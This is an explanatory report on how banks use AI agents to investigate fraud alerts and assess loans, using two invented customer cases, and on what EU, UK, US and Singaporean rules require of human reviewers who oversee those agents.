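# Human oversight of AI agents in fraud investigation and credit assessment

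## How an AI agent works a fraud alert and a loan application

Banks and other lenders decide many thousands of times a day whether a payment is fraudulent and whether an applicant should get credit. Statistical models have helped with both decisions for decades. More recently, some institutions have given parts of this work to AI agents, which collect and weigh evidence, then propose or carry out a decision. Banks that describe these systems publicly usually name a human reviewer as the safeguard, an employee who can approve, change or stop what the agent proposes or has done. How much this protects a customer depends on what the agent does before the reviewer sees the case and on what the bank can still reverse afterwards.

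An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, calling tools and choosing its next step based on what they return. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database search, a credit bureau lookup or a command that blocks a card. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, lists four abilities that distinguish an agent from a language model that only answers prompts: breaking a goal into tasks, calling outside tools and data, keeping track of its state between steps, and revising its plan as it goes. Larger systems split the work among several agents, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Han points out that rearranging the agents can change the financial outcome even when the underlying model stays the same.

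A classifier is a statistical model with a much narrower job than an agent. It takes a fixed list of inputs, such as the amount, the time and the age of the receiving account, and returns a score, but does not look for more information. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes three generations of financial automation (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) and distinguishes them mainly by how much of the work they automate, and less by how sophisticated the model is. Agents have not replaced classifiers. In fraud work, a classifier typically raises the alert and the agent investigates it. In lending, the agent can call a classifier as one of its tools.

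A reviewer knows what a classifier considered because it uses the same inputs for every case. But an agent chooses its evidence as it works, so two similar cases can reach the reviewer with different facts.

### Scores, thresholds and false positives

A fraud classifier gives each payment a score, say between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold the bank has set, the payment becomes an alert, which is a transaction or account that a detection system has marked for investigation.

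Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments in a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier marks 80 of the fraudulent payments and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, or 1%. About 93% of the resulting 1,079 alerts are false positives, meaning legitimate transactions or customers wrongly marked as suspicious. Fraud is so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate payments produces far more false alerts than real ones. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.90, false positives might fall to 300, but the classifier might then mark only 60 of the frauds, leaving 40 unexamined instead of 20. A score of 0.87 need not mean an 87% chance of fraud, since only about 7 in 100 payments scoring above 0.80 in this example are fraudulent.

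Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation*, a vendor's account of a tool at First National Bank of Omaha, reports that the tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35–40%. This implies that a case takes roughly half an hour without the tool. At that rate, investigating each day's 1,079 alerts would take about 540 hours, a full day's work for 67 people.

Alerts that end in a report to the authorities take longer. In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) cite benchmarks of about two hours for an average report and up to 21 hours for a complex one. They also put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance in 2023 at more than $200 billion, and doubt that it achieves much. Danish firms filed over 80,000 reports that year, and fewer than half received any follow-up.

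A bank in this position can hire more investigators, raise the threshold and miss more fraud, or automate part of the investigation. Agents can automate work that used to require a person to read through several systems and write up the findings.

### A fraud alert, step by step

Carol Dunning, an invented customer of an invented US bank, sends $6,400 from her checking account at 9:40 on a Thursday evening to someone she has never paid. The classifier scores the payment at 0.87, above the threshold of 0.80, so the bank's system holds the payment and opens an alert. The agent receives the payment details, the score and an instruction to investigate. It can close the alert and release the payment, or it can freeze the account, draft a suspicious activity report, or do both. A suspicious activity report is a confidential report of suspected financial crime that a bank files with the authorities.

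The agent first requests the account history. It sends the account number and a period, here 24 months, and gets back a list of transactions and logins. Dunning has not sent more than $1,900 at once in that time, and she approved this payment on a phone that the bank first recorded two days ago. The agent has only read data, so nothing in this step is hard to undo. But the choice of period matters, because a 36-month search would have found a $7,200 payment to a roofing firm, and the new payment would have looked less strange.

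The agent next checks the linked accounts by looking up the payee's account number. The account is at the same bank, is 19 days old, and has received four payments of between $3,000 and $7,000 from customers with no visible connection to one another. This pattern fits a mule account, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, but it also fits the account of a builder who has just gone into business. The agent has now read other customers' records, which can't be undone even if the bank discards the finding.

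The agent then searches past cases using a short description of the pattern and retrieves the two closest investigations. Investigators confirmed fraud in one and found a new landscaping business in the other. If either conclusion was wrong, the error now counts as evidence against Dunning or in her favor.

Until this point a reviewer could throw the agent's work away and lose only time. The outcome is different:

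- **Closing the alert** releases $6,400. If a criminal controls the payee's account, the money may be gone before anyone looks again.
- **Freezing the account** protects the money but stops everything else too. Dunning's mortgage payment fails on Friday morning and her card stops working at the pharmacy. The bank can lift a freeze in seconds, but it cannot give her back the weekend.
- **Drafting a report** harms nobody while it remains a draft. A filed report stays with the authorities, and because the bank must keep it confidential, Dunning cannot find out about it or dispute it.

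Axelsen and colleagues built a working prototype of this kind of investigation over eight weeks with a Danish fintech startup, using trades in digital collectibles as test data. The 816,227 transactions set off more than three million alerts, partly because each trade has a buyer and a seller and a single transaction can trigger several alerts. In the paper's sample case, the original alert recorded little more than that the buyer's wallet was new, and the risk score was 10. The agent then found that the buyer and seller had traded back and forth repeatedly over 30 days, always for about $60 to $65 and below the level that triggers identity checks. In its case file, the agent identified possible wash trading, in which parties trade with each other to fake demand, and raised the overall risk score to 70. The agent's own searches produced almost all the material in the file that a reviewer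 would want to judge.

### A loan application, step by step

Luis Ortega, a fictional self-employed electrician, applies for a five-year, $18,000 loan at 11% interest to buy a van. He uploads two tax returns, six months of bank statements and an identity document.

The agent first extracts figures from the documents. Last year's tax return shows a net profit of $50,400, or $4,200 a month. The agent checks this against the bank statements, which show deposits of $29,400 over six months, an average of $4,900 a month. But one deposit of $4,800 was an insurance payout, and without it the average is $4,100. The agent now has three possible figures for Ortega's monthly income and has to choose one to use in the rest of the assessment. A reviewer can still correct this choice easily if the file shows that the agent made it.

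The agent then requests a credit report and sends Ortega's income, existing debts and repayment history to a classifier, which returns a default score of 0.07. In lending, such a score is usually a probability. If it is accurate, 7 of every 100 applicants like Ortega will default, so a lender that refuses them all turns away 93 who would repay. This lender accepts scores up to 0.08. The request for the credit report may leave a mark on Ortega's credit file that other lenders can see, whatever happens to the application.

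The agent then checks the lender's policy, which caps monthly debt payments at 35% of monthly income. Ortega already pays $1,050 a month, and the new loan would add about $391, for a total of about $1,441.

| Monthly income the agent uses | Debt payments as a share of income | Result under the 35% limit |
|---|---|---|
| $4,900 (all deposits) | 29.4% | Passes |
| $4,200 (tax return) | 34.3% | Passes |
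| $4,100 (deposits without the payout) | 35.1% | Fails |

The agent proposes approval if it uses either of the higher figures. If it uses the lowest, it proposes refusal or different terms, such as a loan of $17,000, which would bring the share down to 34.6%. The policy check is simple arithmetic that the agent can get exactly right, but Ortega's result still depends on how the agent treated one deposit two steps earlier.

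Approval and refusal are both hard to reverse. Once the lender has paid out the money and Ortega has bought the van, it cannot withdraw the loan if it finds that it misread a bank statement. If it refuses him, he can apply again, but by then he may have lost the van or borrowed elsewhere at a higher price. The lender also learns about its mistakes slowly or never. *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) quotes Faraz Shafiq, the chief AI products and solutions officer at Wells Fargo, on a borrower who later defaults: "The verification is five years down the road." An applicant who was refused but would have repaid has no chance to show that the lender was wrong.

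Reducing delay is a major reason for lenders to automate this work. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI to prepare credit proposals for small businesses. The time for a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes.

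### Four levels of authority

The same agent, with the same tools, can have very different amounts of power over Dunning and Ortega. Han distinguishes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The two cases fit these levels as follows.

| Level | Dunning's alert | Ortega's application |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | The agent gathers the history, linked accounts and past cases; an investigator decides | The agent extracts figures from the documents; a loan officer does the rest |
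| Recommend | The agent also proposes an outcome, such as a freeze, which an investigator may carry out | The agent proposes approval, refusal or the $17,000 loan |
| Act with approval | The agent prepares the freeze and executes it once a reviewer agrees | The agent issues the offer once a reviewer agrees |
| Act autonomously | The agent freezes the account or releases the payment that evening by itself | The agent approves, refuses or sets the price by itself |

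An agent that acts with approval stops at an approval gate, a point in the case that it cannot pass until a person agrees. A person also decides when the agent only recommends a freeze, but the investigator then has to open the account to carry it out. The investigator may notice something there that a reviewer at a gate, who may only have to press a button, would not see.

Han argues that a lender needs more evidence to justify a decision as the agent's authority grows, even if the model is identical. An agent that summarizes Ortega's file leaves the decision with the loan officer. If the agent can reject his application, the lender must later be able to reconstruct and explain what the agent did. This is a sound approach to accountability, but it can make agents with less authority look safer than they are. If an assisting agent reports "average monthly deposits of $4,900" and leaves out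 the insurance payout, the loan officer bases the decision on a wrong number.

Fully automated credit decisions also predate AI agents. According to the Financial Stability Board, several banks already use conventional models to approve or decline credit applications, particularly for cards and car loans. Unlike these models, an agent also controls which facts enter the decision.

A bank can set a different level for each step of a case. It might let the agent close weak alerts on its own, require approval for a freeze, and accept only a draft of a suspicious activity report. Closing alerts is an attractive step to automate first because most alerts are false positives and closing one doesn't bother the customer, but a real fraud gets through if the agent closes its alert by mistake. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Streamlining the Future of ACH Fraud Detection* (2026) advertises an agent for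 alerts on transfers through ACH, the US network for bank-to-bank payments, and claims that it can cut the number needing human review by 40% or more. With a 40% cut, the agent would settle about 430 of the 1,079 daily alerts above without a person examining them first.

### Forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements, which differ in when a person gets involved. In one, which practitioners often call having a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. This is the only arrangement that can spare Dunning a wrongful freeze altogether, but it is also the slowest, and it requires someone to be working on a Thursday night.

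A human on the loop supervises the running system, watching the agent's overall behavior and stepping in when something looks wrong. The supervisor would notice if freezes jumped from 30 an evening to 300, but one mistaken freeze among the usual 30 would not stand out. The supervisor also needs a way to intervene, and the Financial Stability Board describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

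Reviewing afterwards means examining cases the agent has already settled, usually a sample. If Dunning's case is in Monday's sample, the bank can apologize, refund her late fee and correct the agent's instructions for the next customer, but it can't undo what happened over her weekend. For Ortega, a review some days after a refusal might still be in time, depending on whether the seller of the van will wait.

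The Financial Stability Board adds two arrangements that apply outside the individual case or after it. Under "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy the agent gets and set its limits. "Contestability" lets the customer appeal a decision, such as a refused loan. Customers can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal, so this may work for Ortega but cannot help Dunning challenge a confidential report.

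### What banks had deployed by late 2026

Agents spread quickly through large banks in a single year. Evident (2025), a firm that tracks AI at 50 banks, counted only 9 with an agentic use in production or pilot in August 2025. By August 2026, the firm's founders, Mousavizadeh and Ayles, counted more than half with at least one agentic tool in production. These figures cover all kinds of banking work. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warned in October, in *An agentic bank?*, that the industry had no clear definition of an agent and no good way to gauge the return on investment, so claims of adoption deserve caution.

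Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses an AI agent in its fraud work (CommBank, 2026). The agent searches payments data for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, rather than investigating single alerts like Dunning's. The bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. CommBank calls this human-in-the-loop oversight, which is accurate for the rules. But an approved rule runs in a system that handles more than 20 million payments and sends over 40,000 warnings to customers on an average day, so one wrong approval can affect many people.

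CommBank also reports that fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, and says its fraud detection technology played a part. The Financial Stability Board's report gives the same figures in a case study of an unnamed bank, but credits the agent itself with helping to reduce the losses. CommBank's more modest account is more reliable.

First National Bank of Omaha uses agents closer to the ones in the invented cases. The bank says they halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering, according to Crosman (2026), *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, gives the same 50% reduction and names two of the agents, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence (the deeper checks that banks run on higher-risk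 customers). A bank officer says the problem they solve is having to gather information from many systems by hand, so their role corresponds to assisting on Han's scale.

In lending, banks have been more careful about how they describe the agent's role, and ING and Deutsche Bank both place it at the assist or recommend level. ING piloted an agent in the Netherlands for mortgage applications that would normally need manual assessment. The agent analyzes the application, helps explain possible outcomes and suggests how to move the case forward, and an ING employee makes the final decision on every application. Computer Weekly dates the pilot to March 2026 and reports that the bank was then ready to take the agent live. ING describes a gradual scale-up in which the agent takes on more operational tasks. In an interview for McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank describes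 agents that help draft analyses of corporate loans for credit officers.

Other announcements are still plans. HSBC said in June 2026 that it would use agentic AI to detect financial crime earlier through a partnership with Google Cloud. According to FF News, the bank expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk. The Singaporean bank DBS has chosen 12 large processes to rebuild around agents, but its chief executive told investors in August that the work had only just started.

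Converting whole processes to AI agents is proving slow. Wells Fargo's mortgage process has roughly 1,100 steps, and Shafiq wants to break each into tasks simple enough for the bank to verify the agent's work. Mousavizadeh and Ayles think this kind of ambition explains much of the fall in agentic tools' share of banks' new AI tools, from 30% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second.

Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counted a record 93 new AI uses at the 50 banks in the second quarter, but the banks disclosed outcomes for only 27% of them, down from 41% the quarter before. The outcomes published for fraud and credit agents are mostly about time saved. CommBank and ING both state that an employee makes the final decision, but neither reports how often employees disagree with the agent.

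## What law and bank supervisors require of human review

A bank may give an employee the final say over a loan or a frozen account because of its own policy or because the law requires it. The bank can drop its own policy if review becomes too slow, but a legal duty remains until the law changes. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act lists what the people overseeing certain AI systems must be able to do, and its data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement. The United Kingdom has its own version of the data protection rule, while the United States and Singapore rely more on guidance from bank supervisors. Dunning and Ortega live in the United States. If their cases arose in Frankfurt or Leeds, the customers' rights would be different.

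### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own lending agent is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 deals with the design of the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things. For a loan officer reviewing Ortega's application,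 they would work roughly as follows:

- The officer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions. This would include knowing that the agent sometimes counts an insurance payout as income.
- The officer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Article 14 singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and the lending agent is one.
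- The officer must be able to interpret the output correctly. Ortega's score of 0.07 is a probability of default, and it depends on the income figure that the agent supplied.
- The officer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. If the agent proposes refusal, the officer can still lend.
- The officer must be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a lending agent, this could mean that no offer or refusal goes out and the application stays open.

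All five are abilities, and Article 14 qualifies them with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". A lender could give its officers all five and still have them approve every proposal without opening the file. The article requires an actual act of review for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, and has no equivalent rule for credit decisions. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

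The item on automation bias is particularly weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that focusing on the provider misses causes in the reviewer's working conditions, and questions whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk. A provider could put a warning about over-reliance on the officer's screen, but it doesn't control how many files the officer must finish each day.

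Under Article 26, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the lender, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and must support them. Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. An officer who needs a manager's signature to override the agent, but not to agree with it, has less authority in practice than the job description suggests. The article also leaves the lender free to organize its own resources, so the lender decides how many officers to employ and how long each has for a file.

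The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked for proof of oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organizational chart. A chart can show who is responsible for Ortega's file, but not whether that person has the time and knowledge to find the misread deposit.

Article 26 also requires a lender to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, which gives Ortega a reason to ask what the agent did. The lender must also monitor how the system operates, but a financial institution satisfies this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Bank supervisors' existing rules therefore determine much of what a bank must do to monitor the system. Article 26 has no such provision for the separate duty to appoint competent overseers.

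### When the duties start

Lenders do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for creditworthiness systems and the other stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The omnibus also relaxed the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, but kept Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

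Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act, so standards could give lenders a way to test requirements such as "effectively overseen". The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management for AI providers, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated that month. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

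The duties may not apply to some systems even after 2027. In general, a high-risk system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside a lending agent could be such a change, and banks that want to keep up with new models will often have to decide whether it is.

### Why credit is high-risk and fraud detection is not

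Point 5(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers AI systems meant to assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's recitals, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, credit is on the list because credit assessments determine people's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate discrimination.

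The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this in detail. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to use them as a starting point.

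Under the draft, a self-employed person counts as a natural person, and loans are generally an essential service, except for leisure and travel loans. An agent that assesses Ortega from his tax returns and personal bank statements would therefore be high-risk. But an agent that assesses an incorporated electrical company from its balance sheet would not be, even if Ortega owned the company and backed the loan.

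The European Commission states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. A bank whose agent only recommends a decision on a mortgage, as in ING's pilot, could not avoid the high-risk category just because an employee makes the final decision. The bank must provide human oversight once the system is in that category.

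A narrower exemption applies to systems that do minor work. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, it covers systems that, for example, perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already completed, or carry out a preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

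This exemption matters most for agents at the assist level. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a public benefits system that summarizes medical reports for a case handler. The Commission treats the system as exempt because it only summarizes and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By analogy, an agent that only extracts figures from Ortega's bank statements might be exempt if the loan officer goes back to the statements. The officer would then have a good chance of seeing the insurance payout, but the lender would save less time than it wanted.

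The fraud exception applies only when fraud detection is the system's main intended use. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes this as a narrow reading and notes that the exception does not extend to checks for money laundering. This makes little difference to most anti-money-laundering systems, since they don't assess creditworthiness and so aren't covered by point 5(b).

An agent that only investigates Dunning's alert is therefore outside this high-risk category, and Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to oversee it. The Act does require a competent overseer for the lending agent, because Ortega may lose a van if that agent is wrong about him. This difference is hard to reconcile with the reason for regulating credit systems, since a freeze also cuts Dunning off from her money, and she misses a mortgage payment if the investigating agent is wrong.

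### An agent that does both jobs

Credit assessment is harder to separate from fraud investigation when an agent works through a whole application. For example, Ortega's lender may want to check whether his bank statements are forged as well as whether he can repay.

If a single agent checks the documents for fraud, assesses the loan and then recommends a decision, fraud detection is not its main purpose and the whole agent is high-risk. The lender might then split the work between two agents, with one checking the documents and passing a fraud flag to the other, which assesses the loan. The draft guidelines support two readings of this arrangement. They place a fraud detection system outside point 5(b) even if its output feeds into a credit assessment. But they also treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and they explicitly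 apply this rule to AI agents that work together.

The best way to reconcile the two is probably to look at how separate the fraud check is from the lending agent. A document checker that the bank also uses for new accounts and insurance claims has its own purpose, while one that exists only as the agent's first stage looks like part of the agent. The distinction matters to Ortega because a fraud flag can end his application before anyone assesses his credit. If the checker mistakes the $4,800 insurance payout for a forged deposit, he is refused just as he would be for low income, but possibly without the same right to competent oversight.

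A similar problem arises if the investigation agent leaves a money laundering risk rating on Dunning's record and the bank's lending system uses it when she applies for an overdraft. Under the draft, a money laundering system can become high-risk if the bank links it to credit assessment and intends it to serve both purposes at once. It is less clear whether a later, unplanned use of the rating would also make the system high-risk.

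The European Commission would treat lending as part of a general agent's intended purpose if the vendor sells it for "financial operations" and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent assessing borrowers. A bank that buys a fraud agent and then uses it on loan applications can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the design duties in Article 14.

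### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its rule on automated decisions covers fraud as well as credit. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organizations planning human oversight can look to the GDPR for guidance.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Freezing an account for a weekend could well be significant enough. A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly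 consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The recitals mention fraud monitoring as a purpose that such a law can serve.

Because of the word "solely", banks could try to avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process. European data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result doesn't meet this requirement.

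In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had calculated her score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

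The Court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to the applicant under Article 22.

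A company that sells finished credit assessments from an AI agent is in much the same position as SCHUFA. A lender that runs its own agent is in a different position, because no separate firm receives the result. For that lender, the question is whether the loan officer takes a real part in the decision. The ruling is still relevant because it shows that the Court gives more weight to what determines the outcome in practice than to who formally decides.

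The rate at which officers agree with an agent doesn't by itself show whether they used their own judgment. If an agent recommends refusing 200 applicants and the officers refuse 198 of them, they may have followed the agent blindly or checked all 200 files and found two mistakes. The Court set no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that wants to show real human involvement needs evidence of how its officers reach their decisions, such as results from tests on files with known errors.

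The rule may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This matters for lenders because an employee can nearly always assess a loan application by hand. The proposal was not part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026. Under the new wording, a refused applicant would still have the right to human intervention.

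### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

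The 2025 Act makes automation easier than the GDPR does. For most personal data, a lender can now make significant automated decisions outside the three situations that Article 22 allows. It must instead tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Sensitive data, such as health information, remains under stricter limits. A lender in Leeds can therefore let its agent refuse Ortega without prior review, as long as a person will look at the refusal when he complains. Human review may then come after the harm has happened, and only for customers who ask.

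In its AI guidance from before the 2025 Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that real human involvement must be more than a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the AI's recommendation, and they should weigh it up and consider all the available input data and additional factors.

The ICO's standard is more concrete than Article 14 of the AI Act because it describes what the reviewer has to do with a case. But it fits a classifier, which has fixed inputs, better than an agent that chooses what to look up. A reviewer could read every record that the agent collected on Dunning and still not learn about the roofing payment, which fell outside the agent's 24-month search. For agents, the standard would need to cover the records the agent could have looked up as well as the ones it did.

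The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, gives examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October. The examples come from its supervision and from its testing programs with firms. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He is concerned about accountability. UK law makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a financial firm, and a manager accountable for an AI agent would want to know in advance which controls will be enough.

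### US guidance that leaves out agents

US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for turning down an applicant, but it provides no general right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. Supervisors have set expectations for how banks control their models mainly through guidance.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 model risk guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2. The OCC, which regulates national banks, describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and excludes both from the guidance.

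The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Applied to Ortega's loan, these definitions divide the assessment into three parts:

| Part of Ortega's assessment | Within the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Classifier that estimates the probability of default | Yes |
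| Arithmetic for the 35% debt limit | No |
| Agent that chooses the income figure for both | No |

The guidance covers the classifier's design, testing and monitoring. But a bank could validate the classifier perfectly and still misjudge Ortega because the agent supplied the wrong income. Similarly, in fraud work, the guidance can cover the classifier that raises Dunning's alert but not the agent that investigates it.

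The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance creates no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC bulletin sets no separate standard for agents. According to the bulletin, the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. Banks and the public can comment on such a request, but it creates no duties by itself. Whatever software they use, banks must still follow lending and consumer protection law and meet the general requirement to operate safely and soundly.

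In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. But the worries it describes are about cyberattacks and financial stability, and a freeze on the wrong customer's account is too small for that kind of inquiry to pick up.

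### Singapore's proposed guidelines

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls should be, including human oversight.

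Under this approach, Dunning's investigation and Ortega's loan would go through the same assessment. A bank would have to consider the harm from a wrongful freeze instead of asking whether fraud detection belongs to a regulated category. The weakness is that the bank does the rating itself. If it rates its investigation agent as low-impact because an employee approves each freeze, it could apply weaker controls based on a safeguard it has never tested.

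### Supervisors' doubts about the human in the loop

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have an employee approve an AI agent's decisions.

Staffing figures from fraud work give some support to holding senior management responsible. Dunning's bank would need 67 people to investigate its 1,079 daily alerts in full. If five people approve what an agent proposes, each has a little over two minutes per alert. The bank can truthfully say that a person approved every outcome, but two minutes is not enough to repeat a search of the account history. A reviewer may also be blamed for an error that the bank's staffing made almost impossible to find. Holding senior management responsible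 puts pressure on the people who decide how many reviewers to hire and which actions the agent may take.

Officials also have reasons to prefer controls over the whole system. The Bank of England is responsible for financial stability, and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports its interest in emergency stops for automated trading. Those trades happen too fast for an employee to approve each one. In a fraud investigation, however, the bank can hold a payment for an hour while someone calls the customer.

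Holding an executive accountable also does little to help a customer right after a mistake. If Dunning's bank wrongly freezes her account on Thursday, the responsible executive may improve the agent next month, but her mortgage payment still fails on Friday. An employee can prevent the freeze by calling her and learning that she has a new phone and has hired a builder. The strongest reason to keep a person involved in at least some cases is that they can obtain information that isn't in any of the bank's systems.

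The customer also has a right to human intervention. Under the GDPR, Ortega can ask for a person to reconsider an automated refusal, however good the bank's general controls are. A bank that replaced individual review with accountability at the top would still need staff who can reopen a file and change the result.

Accountability works better as a way to make human review effective than as a replacement for it. An executive who has to answer for wrongful account freezes has a reason to find out how many of them reviewers catch. This works only if the bank supervisor asks for that number. Otherwise the bank can meet a vague duty to be accountable with the same organizational chart it uses to prove human oversight.

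### What the regimes share and what they leave open

The rules would treat the two cases as follows if each customer lived in the place concerned.

| Regime | Ortega's loan | Dunning's freeze | Standard for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered from December 2027 | Not covered if the agent only detects fraud | Competence, training, authority and support; power to override and stop |
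| GDPR | Covered now if the decision is solely automated | Covered now if solely automated and significant enough | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| UK data protection law | Covered if there is no meaningful human involvement | Same test | Meaningful involvement |
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Covers the classifier but not the agent | Covers the classifier but not the agent | None for agents |
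| Singapore's proposal (2025) | Covered | Covered | Human oversight according to risk |

Where these regimes deal with human review, they broadly agree that the bank remains responsible for the outcome and that a reviewer needs real power to change it. Under the EU and UK rules, a person's signature alone is also not enough. The regimes differ most on fraud investigations, where the AI Act requires no overseer and the customer may not know that an agent was involved.

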